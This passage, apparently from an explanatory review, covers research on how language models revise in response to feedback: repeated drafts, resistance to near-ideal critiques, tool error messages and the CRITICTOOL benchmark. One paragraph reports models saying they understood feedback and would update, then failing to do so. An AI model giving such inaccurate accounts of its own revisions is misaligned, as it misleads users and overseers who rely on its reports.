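Both models' internal activations seem to have contained information about what was wrong. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, recorded just before the model began to write. For both models, the classifier correctly identified whether the text was too long or too short in 88.0% of new cases. Its accuracy was similar (90.1%) for Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training, yet that version edited in the right direction only 30.7% of the time. Instruction training therefore seems to have changed how the model used the information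 more than whether the information was present. However, the classifier was tested on a narrower range of requests than the edits were, and a model doesn't necessarily use everything that a classifier can find in its activations.

### Starting from the same draft

A model could also finish with a high score because its first drafts need less work. To separate skill at revising from skill at drafting, Jiang, Liu and colleagues had different models revise identical drafts for 240 exact-length cases. The final success rates in percent were:

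| Who wrote the first draft | Llama 3.1 8B revises | Another model revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | Qwen3 14B: 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | GLM-4 9B: 12.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6 | Qwen3 14B: 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4 | GLM-4 9B: 8.3 |

The task, the draft and the checking program are the same within each row, so only the reviser can account for the gap, which ranges from 42.5 to 77.1 points. Llama did somewhat better with the other models' drafts than with its own, although those differences could be due to chance.

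In CRITIC's experiments, each model revised its own answers using only its own critiques, so a small gain could mean that the model wrote poor critiques or that it used good ones poorly.

### Returning to earlier drafts

The model repeated an earlier draft exactly in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the failed lexical runs and 90.2% of the failed compositional runs. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and in 71% of the failed compositional ones.

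Runs in which the model had repeated itself by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the draft was from its target. The researchers also continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, but only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

The local models used greedy decoding, which makes repetition more likely. But in a smaller test with random sampling, the success rates of three of them changed by only a few points, so greedy decoding can't be the main reason for their failures.

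Copying may be part of the explanation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to write a particular faulty tool call before and after that call and its error message appeared in their context. All six models became more likely to write it. With greedy decoding, they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, up from none. Most of the increase came from having the call in the context, whatever message followed it. The models could sometimes use the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was much stronger.

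Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether deleting old mistakes keeps models from copying them. They took runs that had begun to repeat and removed everything except the task, the current draft and the report on it. On the exact-length tasks, the chance that the next attempt was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common, and success mostly stayed about the same. CRITIC already discards the critiques from earlier rounds, so its prompt may avoid some copying, but these results give little reason to expect much benefit.

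A revision can also differ from the previous version without addressing the feedback. In one case from *Seq@K* (2026), the model was told that it should have declined an off-topic question. Each revision still answered the question, arguing that AI doesn't make painting irrelevant, and changed only the recommended side job, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Even revisions that addressed every complaint often failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met.

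### Critiques written with the right answer available

A word count is unambiguous, but a model has to understand a critique of its reasoning before it can apply it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models respond to nearly ideal critiques. One model answered a question, a second model that had the correct answer wrote feedback on the attempt, and the first model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge.

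Better feedback led to better answers. Three Llama models improved least when they were told only that their answers were wrong, more when they wrote their own reflections, and most when they received critiques from a stronger model. But accuracy levelled off below the level the researchers thought such feedback should allow, even for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

They then had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the problems that Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved after ten rounds. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 96% of the cases they checked. The percentages of unsolved problems were:

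| Dataset | Feedback not used, standard | Feedback not used, extended thinking | Faulty feedback, standard | Faulty feedback, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 100.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

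These are shares of the remaining failures, so they don't show how often Claude 3.7 ignored good feedback overall. Some may be based on very few problems. For example, the GPQA figures with extended thinking exactly match six failures of one kind and one of another. The label also covers both keeping a wrong answer despite the critique and trying to follow the critique but being unable to solve the problem. The second seems quite likely on competition mathematics.

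Faulty feedback still accounted for at least a quarter of the failures on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, even though the critic had the right answer. Critiques in a CRITIC run will presumably be faulty more often, because the model has to find the evidence itself.

The researchers tried to reduce the resistance by increasing the sampling randomness each round, which barely helped. They also had the model write 25 answers at a time and discarded any it had already given. Accuracy rose but stayed below the target. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would have to reach the right one by its fourth attempt. The shortfall there suggests that in some cases all 25 answers repeated earlier mistakes.

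Confidence seems to be part of the cause. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same final answer. If $P_i$ is the estimated probability of group *i*, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

The entropy of a model's sampled answers is 0 when every sample agrees and about 0.69 when two answers are equally likely. Feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers when entropy was low, and roughly 40% to 80% when it was high. However, the samples came from a prompt that already included the previous answer and the feedback. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer after reading the feedback will have low entropy by definition, so low entropy is partly the same thing as the resistance it is meant to explain.

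Resistance to feedback had little to do with how many reasoning steps a problem needed or how well known its subject was, and different models failed to use feedback on different questions. When the models were asked about the feedback, their replies stated that they understood it in more than 95% of cases and that they would update their view in more than 96%, including cases where they then failed to. An admission of error in a critique is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be better.

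Feedback can still help models revise their answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions written with and without outside feedback, so both conditions included a second attempt. On naturally occurring problems, feedback raised a large model's resolution rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. On artificially damaged responses, the large model's rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The small model gained more from feedback but still did worse with it than the large model did without it.

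### What a tool should return when a request fails

Since models differ so much in how they use feedback, it may help to make the tool's messages easier to act on. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested this with an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The API converted recipes and rejected requests that broke its rules. Models could retry up to five times, and a rejection took one of three forms:

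- a generic message that the recipe had failed validation;
- a diagnosis in plain English, such as that coconut milk isn't traditional in French cooking;
- the same diagnosis plus a structured repair hint, with a named action and the exact value to use.

Each model attempted ten tasks three times with each form, making 30 runs per cell. The success rates in percent were:

| Model | Generic message | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and repair hint |
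|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Models retried 4.0–4.6 times on average with generic messages, 2.6–2.8 times with a diagnosis, and 1.3–2.0 times with a repair hint. The hints also roughly halved the tokens the Claude models used per success.

The hints' advantage over a diagnosis alone was statistically significant for both Claude models but not for GPT-4o mini, where the difference was four runs out of 30. Even the significant results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test treats three attempts at the same task as independent.

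Canedo and Chethan conclude that structure matters more than verbosity, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because only the repair hints contained the fix. One rule required a particular brand of certified gluten-free flour, which a model was unlikely to guess when told only that it needed a certified brand. Across the three models, the diagnosis alone succeeded in one of nine runs and the hint in all nine. When the diagnosis made the fix obvious, by saying that meringue shouldn't contain baking powder, both kinds of feedback succeeded every time.

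In an earlier version of the experiment, the plain-English messages accidentally included the fixes and did about as well as the structured hints. This also suggests that a message's content matters more than its format. However, the agent's software copied suggested values into the next request before calling the model again, so some of the repairs may not have depended on the model.

Agents can still fail when given a precise hint. On one task that involved scaling a recipe, they succeeded in eight of nine runs with the diagnosis alone and in six with the hint. With the hint, some agents applied the new amount to the wrong ingredient, whereas with only the diagnosis they worked out the amounts correctly. On another task, the hint was to replace vegan cheese with nutritional yeast. Agents often added the yeast but left the cheese in, and only three of nine runs succeeded.

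Canedo and Chethan repeated the test on a billing API with strict rules about refunds. Repair hints succeeded in all 90 runs, while a diagnosis (47.8%) was hardly better than a generic message (45.6%). The same people wrote the rules, the tasks and the hints, so a perfect score isn't very surprising. But the result shows that an accurate explanation can help very little if it leaves out what the model needs for the next request.

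### Noticing that a tool call has gone wrong

A model that chooses the wrong tool but gives it valid inputs can get back a normal result, with no error message to show that something has failed. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to CRITIC despite its name, tested whether 14 models could recognise and recover from faulty tool calls. Four of its five error types come from the model: choosing an unsuitable tool, inventing a tool that doesn't exist, giving a tool the wrong input fields, and giving it the wrong values. The fifth covers outside problems such as timeouts and missing permissions.

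For the model's own errors, the researchers stopped a task partway through, sometimes after inserting a mistake, and checked whether the model noticed, named the type of error and corrected it. They included correct steps too, because a model that flags everything would otherwise look good. For outside problems, the model should retry a limited number of times, then move on to another part of the task or ask the user for help. Some of the scores out of 100 were:

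| Model | Detecting an error | Naming its type | Correcting the tool | Retrying after an outside problem | Ending the retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 69.7 | 86.1 | 21.0 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.6 | 55.7 | 84.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 52.8 | 82.6 | 36.9 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.5 | 59.8 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.1 | 29.4 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 73.2 |

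All five models were better at choosing the right tool on the second attempt than at identifying the type of mistake. The two scores measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the CRITIC traces in which a program improved without a correct diagnosis. Writing out a chain of thought improved the models' results on the benchmark.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, although it rarely retried after an outside problem. Retrying counts for only 5% of that score, which seems low because many real tool errors may go away with time. GPT-4o also generated many of the test errors and simulated some of the tools' responses, which may have raised its score. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

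The models often failed to notice that they had chosen the wrong tool when it ran normally. Inventing a tool or entering an invalid input was easier to catch because it usually triggered an error message that helped them recover. CRITIC's search tool can also fail without an error message, since a query about the wrong person still returns an accurate passage.
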